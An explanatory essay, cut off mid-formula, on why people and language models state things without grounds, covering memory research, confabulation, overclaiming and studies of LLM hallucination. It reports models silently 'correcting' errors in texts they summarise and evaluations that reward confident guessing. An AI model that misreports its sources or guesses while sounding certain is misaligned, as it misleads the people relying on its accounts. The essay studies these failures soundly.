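# What keeps people and language models from saying things they have no grounds for

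## What unsupported content is

Unsupported content is any statement that a speaker presents as fact without adequate grounds in memory, evidence or a supplied source. The speaker may be a person or a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Examples include a patient with a memory disorder describing a business trip he never took and a chatbot giving the name and date of a court case that doesn't exist. Neurologists and psychologists have studied such statements in people for more than a century, and computer scientists began studying them in machines much later. Both groups want to know where the statements come from and why more of them aren't expressed.

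### Truth and grounds

Whether a statement is true and whether the speaker had grounds for it are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Suppose someone asks a colleague when the last train leaves, and she answers "23:14".

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| She had grounds | She read it on this week's timetable, and the train leaves at 23:14. | She read it on this week's timetable, but the operator moved the train that afternoon. |
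| She had no grounds | She picked a time that sounded about right, and happened to hit it. | She picked a time that sounded about right, and the last train left at 22:40. |

Everything in the bottom row is unsupported content, including the lucky guess, even though nobody missed a train because of it. The colleague who guessed right did the same thing as the colleague who guessed wrong, and her answer about a different train tomorrow will be no more reliable. In the top right corner, the timetable was wrong, and the colleague had every reason to say what she said.

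Language models make lucky guesses too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Someone who saw only a correct answer would give it full marks, but it is hard to see what grounds that answer had that the wrong one lacked. Most tests of language models compare answers with a key, so they measure whether an answer is correct (the columns of the table) but not whether the model had grounds for it (the rows). A model that guesses well therefore appears better informed than it is.

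How much ground a statement needs depends on the stakes, and there is no sharp line between enough and too little. A glance at a timetable is enough for answering a colleague who is planning her evening, but not for answering an engineer who is about to send a crew onto the track. The speaker's wording also matters. If she says "Quarter past eleven, I think, but check", she is presenting a guess as a guess, so it is not unsupported content even if she has nothing to go on.

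### Lies, mistakes, stories and bullshit

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. This definition depends on the speaker's belief and intention, while whether content is unsupported depends on the speaker's grounds. The two often overlap, because a liar usually has no grounds for what he asserts, but he knows this, so his lie doesn't come from failing to notice that he lacks them.

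A lie can also be true. The encyclopedia retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery. The man is in fact there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied and had no support for his statement, even though it was true.

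Honest error is the reverse case, in which the speaker believes what he says and it is false. The encyclopedia's example is a man named George who tells someone that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he believes it, he isn't lying, however wrong he is. Whether his statement is supported depends on his evidence. If he had a careful intelligence report in front of him, he belongs in the top row of the table, and if he had a hunch, in the bottom row. The extreme case of sincerity without evidence is confabulation, a false account that a person gives with no intent to deceive.

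Fiction doesn't count as unsupported content because the novelist doesn't present it as fact. If a biographer copied a novel's description of an invented duke into a biography, the same sentences would become unsupported content. A story that a model writes on request doesn't count either, unless somebody pastes it into a report as a case study.

Of the concepts close to unsupported content, bullshit is the hardest to separate from it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt says in *On Bullshit* that the mark of bullshit is indifference to how things really are. His example is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein, who visited a friend, Fania Pascal, after she had her tonsils out. She croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and Wittgenstein answered in disgust that she had no idea what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, Pascal wasn't trying to get the description right,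 which is different from lying or making a careless mistake.

A liar has to think he knows the truth, since he means to steer people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need to think he knows it, and he hides that he doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, because the problem with it, as with a counterfeit, is how it was made. He also says that people bullshit when their obligations or opportunities to speak about a topic exceed their knowledge of it.

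That condition also produces unsupported content, but the two are different. A patient who confabulates may care a great deal about getting his past right, so he isn't bullshitting, even though he has no grounds for what he says. A salesman may read out a true, well-documented fact only because it suits him, and he would have said the opposite just as readily. On Frankfurt's account that is bullshit, even though the statement has support. Frankfurt's category depends on the speaker's attitude, which makes it awkward to apply to a machine.

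### How a language model produces a statement

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.85, "Sydney" 0.10 and all other tokens a combined 0.05. (The numbers are invented, but the shape is typical.) The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. With these numbers, one run in ten produces "Sydney", and the rest of the text has to continue from that word. The random seed, a number that starts off the random draws, determines which run a user gets. The software doesn't look up the answer unless developers have attached a search tool or a database.

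The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues text of any kind, true or false. In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant using example answers written by people or other models, ratings of its replies, and rewards for correct results. They can also train it to say that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention.

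A model can have grounds in two places: its weights, which hold what it retained from training, and the text in front of it, including any document that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches. Anyone can check the text, but nobody can simply read off from the weights whether a given fact is there. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) treat a fact as accessible to the model if at least one equivalent phrasing of the question, or one change of instruction or sampling settings, brings out the right answer. This indirect test is sensible but generous, because a guess will also sometimes be right given enough attempts.

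### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, because a model's grounds may lie in its weights or in a document. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, treats this as one of the two basic distinctions in the field. The other is between intrinsic errors, which contradict the text the model was given, and extrinsic errors, which conflict with its training data or with reality. In one of his examples, an article says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the agency rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error.

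The two standards usually agree because most source documents are mostly right. When the source is wrong, a faithful summary repeats its errors, and a summary that corrects or omits them may misreport what the source says.

### Some hard cases

A witness hears from a neighbour she has good reason to trust that a van was white, and she repeats this to the police in good faith. The van was grey. If she says that the neighbour told her it was white, her statement is true and she has perfect grounds for it. If she says flatly that the van was white, the neighbour's word gives her some grounds, and most people would call this an honest mistake, although a court might want better evidence. But if she says that she *saw* a white van, she adds a claim about how she knows, and she has no grounds for that claim. People slip from "the van was white" to "I saw a white van" without noticing. Working out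 where a memory came from is a separate skill, which psychologists call source monitoring.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims also helps when it cites an invented source for a real finding. "Smoking causes lung cancer (Harlow and Pike, 1971)" claims that smoking causes lung cancer, which is true and very well supported. It also claims that Harlow and Pike published work in 1971 that supports this finding, and if the speaker made them up, that claim is unsupported. The truth of the first claim is no evidence for the second. It may even make the invention harder to catch, because a reader who knows the finding is sound has little reason to look up the reference.

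A model can produce unsupported content by correcting a mistake. Suppose a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is right about Confucius, but a summary is a claim about what a text contains, and the essay doesn't contain this. The teacher now thinks the student knows who Confucius was. The correction is unsupported by the definition above because the model's weights are good grounds for a claim about Confucius but not for a claim about the essay.

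The Confucius example comes from *Harmful Factuality*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages with the names of people, places and so on already marked, and replaced names with wrong ones in two ways. In the first, they added a little random noise to the string of numbers that represents a name inside a language model and took the nearest word, so "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the second, they had a model such as GPT-4o supply a wrong name of the same type. They then asked eight models from OpenAI and Meta to summarise the altered passages, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They counted a silent correction whenever the output contained the original name but not the planted one.

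In summaries of the passages altered with noise, GPT-4o silently restored 5.35% of the original names and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini restored 2.81%. These rates are low partly because summaries leave most things out. For 83% of the planted errors, GPT-4o's summary included neither the original name nor its replacement. When either name did appear, GPT-4o had silently corrected the error about a third of the time (5.35 points out of 16.66). With the second kind of swap, the share was about a tenth. That lower share is probably the better guide to ordinary mistakes, because the noise method reduces even a name of several words to a single token. Some of its swaps may therefore have looked like misprints, which a human editor might also fix.

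A name's position in the passage mattered a lot. Under the noise method, GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the names in the first quarter of a passage and under 1% of those in the last quarter. Li and colleagues also argue that larger models correct more because they hold more knowledge of the world. The Llama results fit that explanation. In summaries under the noise method, the model with 8 billion weights restored 4.78% of the names, and the one with 1 billion restored 1.88%. But o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had the highest rate in that test, 7.65%, so size can't be the only factor.

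An instruction to use only the given text cut the rate for GPT-4.1 from over 5% to below 2.5%. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may well have changed since. The conflict will remain as models improve, because models with more knowledge can detect more errors in their sources. A model can satisfy both standards by reporting what is in the text and then openly stating that it is wrong. GPT-4o's summaries contained both names for only 0.65% of the planted errors, and some of those summaries were muddled rather than open corrections.

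### Hallucination or confabulation

A model's unsupported statements are usually called "hallucinations", a term many people dislike. In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience with nothing there to cause it, but a chatbot that invents a reference has not misperceived anything. *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, argues for "confabulation" for this reason. People who confabulate produce false memories, sometimes elaborate ones and often in answer to a question, without meaning to deceive or knowing that the memories are false. This resembles what a chatbot does. The post adds that using "hallucination" loosely stigmatises people who have hallucinations.

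In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" as descriptions of what language models do. They argue that both require some concern with the truth, and that developers design language models only to give the impression of representing the world accurately. They use Frankfurt's term "bullshit" instead and distinguish two kinds. Hard bullshit requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims, while soft bullshit, as Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, requires only that the speaker doesn't care what the truth is.

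The soft version avoids the question of whether a program can intend anything, but it may be too broad. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, yet nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it so that the readings follow the temperature. The important question is therefore how far a model's output depends on the facts, which has to be tested empirically whatever word we choose.

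Farquhar and colleagues accept that the metaphor needs care, but they keep "hallucination" because the word is established and refers to something important. However, researchers use it to mean many different things. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. They also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

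Switching to "confabulation" doesn't help, because the technical literature now uses that word in two conflicting senses. For Farquhar and colleagues a model confabulates when its answer is wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For Kim and colleagues it confabulates when it is wrong, without any sign of doubt, under every rephrasing and setting they try. An error that some rephrasing cures they call a semantic illusion. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

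| What happens when one asks repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, with a different answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, with the same answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The match is rough, since one group varies only the seed and the other mainly the wording. Still, anyone who reads that a method "detects confabulations" has to find out whose definition is meant. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to keep "confabulation" for people, except when reporting an author who uses it differently, and to use "hallucination" for unsupported or false statements that a model makes without any sign of doubt.

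### Confidence, and the checks on a speaker

Signs of doubt are only useful if they are reliable. Calibration measures that reliability by comparing a speaker's confidence with the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the other half. If it is well calibrated, about 45 of the first 50 answers and about 30 of the second 50 are right. If only 35 and 28 are right, its accuracy is 70% and 56%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, an average of 12.

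The confidence may be a figure the speaker states or one researchers compute from a model's token probabilities, and the two can differ. A speaker can also be well calibrated without knowing the answer. For example, someone who gives 50% for heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any toss will land.

People and language models work very differently inside, but the same rough scheme fits both. A generator proposes things to say. In a person, this is memory, imagination and the machinery of speech, and in a model it is the prediction and sampling of tokens. Internal checks are processes inside the speaker that judge a candidate statement and can hold it back. A witness uses one when she stops to ask herself whether she saw the van or only heard about it. A model uses one when its internal activity marks a name as unfamiliar and leads it to abstain.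 External checks are everything outside the speaker that tests, corrects or punishes a statement, such as a timetable, a search tool, an editor or a cross-examining barrister.

A model that rereads its own draft before replying is running an internal check, while a second model that reads the draft provides an external check. A person's own notes are also external, because they stay the same when her memory changes.

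A check can fail by letting an unsupported statement through or by holding back a well-supported one, as when a witness who did see the van decides that she can't be sure. A speaker who never asserted anything would produce no unsupported content but would be no use to anyone. Judging a check therefore requires knowing how many unsupported statements it stops and how many supported ones.

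## How people come to say things they have no grounds for

Brain damage makes some patients confabulate, but healthy people who are trying to be honest often say things they have no grounds for too. Some of these claims start in memory, some start in the reasoning people do when they answer a question or explain a choice, and some arise just because another person is waiting for an answer.

### Remembering as reconstruction

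The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it out from memory about 15 minutes later, then again after days, months or years. As he reported in *Remembering* (1932), their versions got shorter and more English. Canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. Bartlett concluded that people remember a general impression and a few striking details of what they read, and rebuild the rest from a schema, an organised body of past experience about how such things usually go.

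If someone retelling a story rebuilds a passage they don't remember and presents it as part of the original, that passage is unsupported content. Bartlett hadn't pressed his readers very hard to be accurate. When Gauld and Stephenson repeated his procedure in 1967 with strict instructions not to guess, people made fewer errors and could often pick out their own inventions afterwards. So some of what Bartlett took for distorted memory was probably invention that people could have left out.

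### John Dean and the tapes

Memories of events outside the laboratory can seldom be checked against a record, but John Dean's memories of the Watergate scandal could. In June 1972, police arrested five men in the offices of the Democratic National Committee, and senior officials in Richard Nixon's White House tried to hide their own involvement. A year later Dean, who had been Nixon's counsel, described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in a 245-page statement. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The senators then learned that conversations in the Oval Office had been recorded.

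Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared the testimony with the published transcripts of two conversations. The first was on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven minor figures. Dean testified that Nixon opened by saying that his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted, that Dean had done a good job, and that Nixon was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also said he had warned that the matter might one day unravel. None of this is in the opening of the transcript. Dean had told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean didn't mention that phrase. Neisser thinks Dean was describing the meeting as he wished it had gone.

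Dean remembered the second conversation, on 21 March 1973, more accurately. He had asked for a private meeting to tell Nixon how serious things were, and his account of the first hour had the gist right. He had prepared that hour as a report, and he probably went over it many times afterwards. He also remembered telling Nixon that there was a cancer on the presidency, but he wrongly recalled warning him that it would kill the President. He forgot almost everything that happened after Haldeman came in.

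Nixon said several times that day that he could get a million dollars for the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the remark but placed it on 13 March. He told the senators that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it. The transcript for 13 March contains no such remark.

Dean got the gist of the September meeting wrong as well as the details, although people often say he got the gist right. He was right, more generally, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it and was willing to pay. Neisser called such memories "repisodic" because what feels like one episode stands for a series of similar ones.

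Senator Howard Baker's questioning made things worse because he kept asking for Nixon's exact words. Dean first said he couldn't recall one remark. When pressed, he said Nixon had told him he appreciated how difficult the job had been, and agreed that this was close to the exact language. Neisser suspects that the exchange made Dean more credible overall.

Dean is only one man, and he had a great deal at stake. Neisser guesses that reconstruction played a larger part in his testimony than it usually does in memory, because Dean was ambitious and inclined to put himself at the centre of events. A fair test of ordinary memory would need many people with no reason to flatter themselves.

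### The word that wasn't on the list

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott ran such a test in *Creating False Memories* (1995), adapting a method James Deese used in the 1950s. They took a common word, such as "sleep", and listed words that people associate with it: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. "Sleep" itself was not on the list.

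In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words each and, after each list, wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled about 65% of the words they had heard and also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. They then took a recognition test that mixed words from the lists with new ones, and rated each word from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old".

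| Type of word in the first experiment's recognition test | Judged old | Judged old and sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word (such as "sleep") | 84% | 58% |
| New and unrelated | 2% | 0% |

The second experiment used lists of 15 words, and false recall rose to 55%. This time the students also said whether they *remembered* each word they recognised, meaning that they could mentally relive hearing it, or just *knew* it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to remember 58% of the missing words and 57% of the words they had really heard. They wrongly recognised the missing word 81% of the time for those lists, and 72% of the time for lists they hadn't tried to recall. Trying to recall a list apparently strengthens the false memory. This may be relevant to Dean, who repeated his written statement to Baker almost unchanged and,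 Neisser suspects, was by then remembering the statement rather than the meeting.

Many students may have thought of "sleep" while they listened and later mistaken their own thought for a word they had heard, which would be a failure of source monitoring. This explains the ratings better than guessing does. A list full of beds and blankets makes "sleep" a sensible guess, but a person who is guessing shouldn't report reliving the moment.

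How often people falsely recall a word depends heavily on the word list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of people falsely recalled "sleep" and "window", but only about 10% falsely recalled "king". The lists were designed to produce false memories, so rates like 40% or 55% don't measure how often memory goes wrong in general.

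False content can come from other people too. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed students slides of a car accident in which a red Datsun stopped at a road sign. Later they asked some students a question that mentioned the wrong sign, either a yield sign when the students had seen a stop sign or the reverse. When these students had to choose which slide they had seen, 41% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those whose question had named the right sign. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. A misleading question can lead a witness to report something he never saw, but it is less clear whether the question damages the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that many misled people had never noticed the original detail and just accepted the one in the question. When they let people choose between the original item and a new one, misled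 people did about as well as everybody else.

### Knowing better and answering anyway

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", including people who know that the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They told people in advance that some questions would contain a mistake, and checked afterwards that they knew the relevant facts. According to a summary of the research in Buttner (2002), people missed the mistake on average 52.3% of the time when they read questions on a screen for five seconds each, 35.8% when they read questions in a booklet, and 26.5% when they verified statements in a booklet. The first figure is based on only four questions, so the choice of questions may explain part of the difference between formats.

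The usual explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept a close enough match without checking every word. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament patriarchs with a story about water, so a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark fits the remembered story well. If the question named Nixon instead, hardly anyone would miss the error. A shared surname can have the same effect. People accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

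Politeness can't explain most of these failures, because Erickson and Mattson had warned their participants and asked them to report mistakes. Without such a warning, someone who says "two" may have noticed the slip and politely answered what the speaker meant, as people often do in conversation. Partial matching is also useful, since most questions don't contain a planted error and checking every word would make conversation tiring.

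### Invented reasons

People can also have little basis for what they say about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all denied it.

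In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight cues of this kind, memorising the pair raised the share who gave the expected word (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

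Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked why they made a choice work out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than consulting a record of what went on in their minds. The best evidence for this is that when people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted what would influence the participants, their predictions resembled the participants' own mistaken reports. On this account, a stated reason is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

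The individual experiments are open to several objections, some of which Nisbett and Wilson raise themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The student whose mother used Tide may have been partly right. If cues raised the rate of the expected word from 10% to 20%, about half of the cued students who gave it would have given it anyway.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested the wrong thing, because people can introspect on the process of deciding but not on the causes of the decision. It also argues that the study confused introspection with reasoning and looking back. These arguments may well answer the study's case against introspection, but they don't give the shoppers any grounds for what they said about causes.

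Nisbett and Wilson could show only that the reasons a group gave didn't fit its choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

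Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who noticed the trick because it was performed clumsily, which left 354 swaps. Participants caught 46 of these, or 13%, at the time. The total was no more than 26% even after including every swap that anyone claimed in a later interview to have noticed. When participants had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they still caught no more than 27% at the time. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

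Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining ones they had. Some of their reasons can't have been the real ones. One person who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Most of the explanations were too general to assign to either face. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice if someone swapped their choice.

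The experimenters relied on participants to speak up about the swaps, so they may have missed people who felt something was odd but said nothing. Johansson and colleagues accept that asking outright after each trial would probably have revealed more detections, and they have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. But they wanted to study people who had no reason to be suspicious, as is usual in conversation. The effect isn't limited to photographs. Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped the contents of sample containers after people had chosen between two flavours or scents, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

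In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people got the face they wanted but through an incorrect movement, and they rejected it with very high confidence. So people do monitor their choices, but they may rely more on what their hand did than on what they end up holding.

An older and more dramatic case comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose surgeons had treated their epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In such a patient, the left half usually does the talking and sees only the right side of the visual field. In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, chose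 a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of his brain that spoke hadn't seen the snow, but it produced a reason at once. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. A handful of patients is too little evidence for that conclusion. They had had years of epilepsy and major brain surgery, and this patient had to explain the shovel only because the surgery had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. The face experiment is better evidence that healthy people do something similar, though it doesn't show which part of the brain is responsible.

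### Answering because an answer is expected

In all these experiments, somebody asked a question, and admitting ignorance would have been slightly awkward. Psychologists have studied this pressure more directly by asking people about things that don't exist.

In the early 2000s, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues built a questionnaire that asks people how familiar they are with 150 names and terms from fields such as history, science and art. One in five is invented, and claiming to know these is called overclaiming. Comparing a person's answers on the real and invented items shows how well they can tell the two apart. Suppose one person claims to know 80% of the real items and 10% of the invented ones, and another claims 90% and 60%. The second person claims to know more of the real items but is much worse at distinguishing them from the invented ones.

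Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed to know more invented financial terms than others did, regardless of how much they really knew. Warning participants that some of the terms were fictitious didn't remove this link. In the last study, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one to change how knowledgeable they felt. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist. This is the most convincing of the results because it shows that feeling like an expert can cause overclaiming, not just correlate with it.

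A follow-up, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), reported that true experts overclaim less, while people who only believe themselves to be experts overclaim more. Real and perceived expertise are hard to separate in everyday life, since people who know a lot usually know that they do.

An invented term differs somewhat from an invented fact, however. "Annualized credit", one of the fake financial terms, combines two real words that could easily go together, so a person who reports vague familiarity with it isn't claiming much. But if he starts to explain what it means, he is saying something he has no grounds for.

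In *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, studied explanations of that kind, using "bullshitting" in Frankfurt's sense. According to Poynter (2018), 594 people in his first experiment, which was online, read about a man called Jim who had pulled out of a city council race and gave their thoughts on why. Petrocelli varied whether they got background information about Jim, whether they felt obliged to give an opinion, and whether their audience knew Jim well.

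People bullshitted more when they knew nothing about Jim, when they felt obliged to say something, and when their audience was ignorant too. The obligation mattered more than the audience. According to The Psychologist, uninformed people who felt obliged to have an opinion bullshitted a lot even when they knew their audience was better informed. Without that obligation, the risk of being caught deterred them. In a second experiment, people justifying their views on subjects such as nuclear weapons and capital punishment bullshitted less when they had signs that it would be hard to get away with.

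The Jim experiment relied on what people admitted about themselves, according to Big Think, so it may miss the people who are worst at noticing that they have no evidence. Asking someone to suggest why a stranger dropped out of an election also invites speculation, and speculation that everyone recognises as such isn't unsupported content. Still, the finding about obligation fits what happened to Dean when Baker wouldn't accept "I can't recall it". And *The psychology of bullshitting*, which reports nine studies, found that people's own accounts of how often they bullshit are related to how they do on overclaiming tasks, and that the habit is distinct from lying.

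### Missing, misapplied and misattributed knowledge

Sometimes a speaker lacks the knowledge he needs and fills the gap with something plausible. Sometimes he has relevant knowledge but uses it carelessly or where it doesn't fit. And sometimes he has the information but is wrong about where it came from.

| What goes wrong | Cases | What the speaker would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Invented financial terms, Jim's motives, reasons for swapped faces, the patient's shovel | That nothing in memory answers the question |
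| Misapplied knowledge | Moses and the ark, Bartlett's boats | That the knowledge doesn't fit this question or this story |
| Misattributed knowledge | "Sleep" on the word list, a road sign taken from a question, Nixon's million dollars on the wrong day | Whether he perceived it, heard it from someone else or thought of it himself, and when |

The boundaries aren't sharp. Dean's account of September could go in the first row, because he had lost the conversation, or in the second, because he filled it in from what he knew about the people in the room. A driver misled about a road sign may never have noticed the real one. But the distinction matters because the errors have different remedies. A diary might have helped Dean date the conversation about the million dollars correctly, but it wouldn't help someone who answers "two" about Moses, since he already knows that it was Noah.

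## Why language models produce unsupported statements

People often fill a gap in their knowledge with something plausible because somebody expects an answer, and language models do much the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation of why models do this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove these errors because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

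### Producing statements and judging them

The argument about pretraining starts from the fact that a language model can also be used to judge whether statements are valid, by accepting those to which it assigns a high enough probability. A model that produced almost only valid statements could therefore also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones. So if no method can tell them apart on some subject, a model that produces statements about that subject will make errors.

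To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

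error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. One of the judge's two possible mistakes is to accept a false statement. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

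Suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. Only a little of that can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The term |V|/|E| allows for the valid part. The term δ allows for poor calibration and is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

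Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because pretraining adjusts the model to fit the training text better. If the two shares differed, scaling the probability of everything above the threshold up or down would improve that fit.

A stranger's birthday is a good test of the inequality. Suppose a model has no information about the date and gives each of 365 days the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong, and its misclassification rate is 50%. Both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives a lower bound of 99.5% on the model's error rate, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

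The inequality is much less useful when few errors are possible. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is at least 1, which cancels out the rest of the bound, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. The inequality also gives only a minimum error rate. The actual rate can be higher because real training text contains many falsehoods, and models repeat some of them.

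The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce language one word at a time. They attribute errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, although a particular design can add more.

Some errors do come from a poor design or a poor fit. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. Such models receive words as tokens, in this case something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. But more working can't produce a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data, because there is nothing to work it out from.

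### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays and many other small facts about people and places follow none. Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate on such facts to the number of singletons, which are questions that the training text answers exactly once.

A tiny training text might contain ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two come from the obituaries of two people mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, which here is 20%. Alan Turing found that this rate estimates the chance that the next item drawn from the same source will be new. A fifth of further birthday statements should therefore concern people whose birthdays are not in the text, and a base model that names a date for those people will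 almost always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday in the text, including the singletons, which appear only once. It still errs at about the singleton rate because of the people whose birthdays it never saw, so the proof doesn't require models to forget singletons.

The exact theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. With a probability of at least 99%, it gives

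error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

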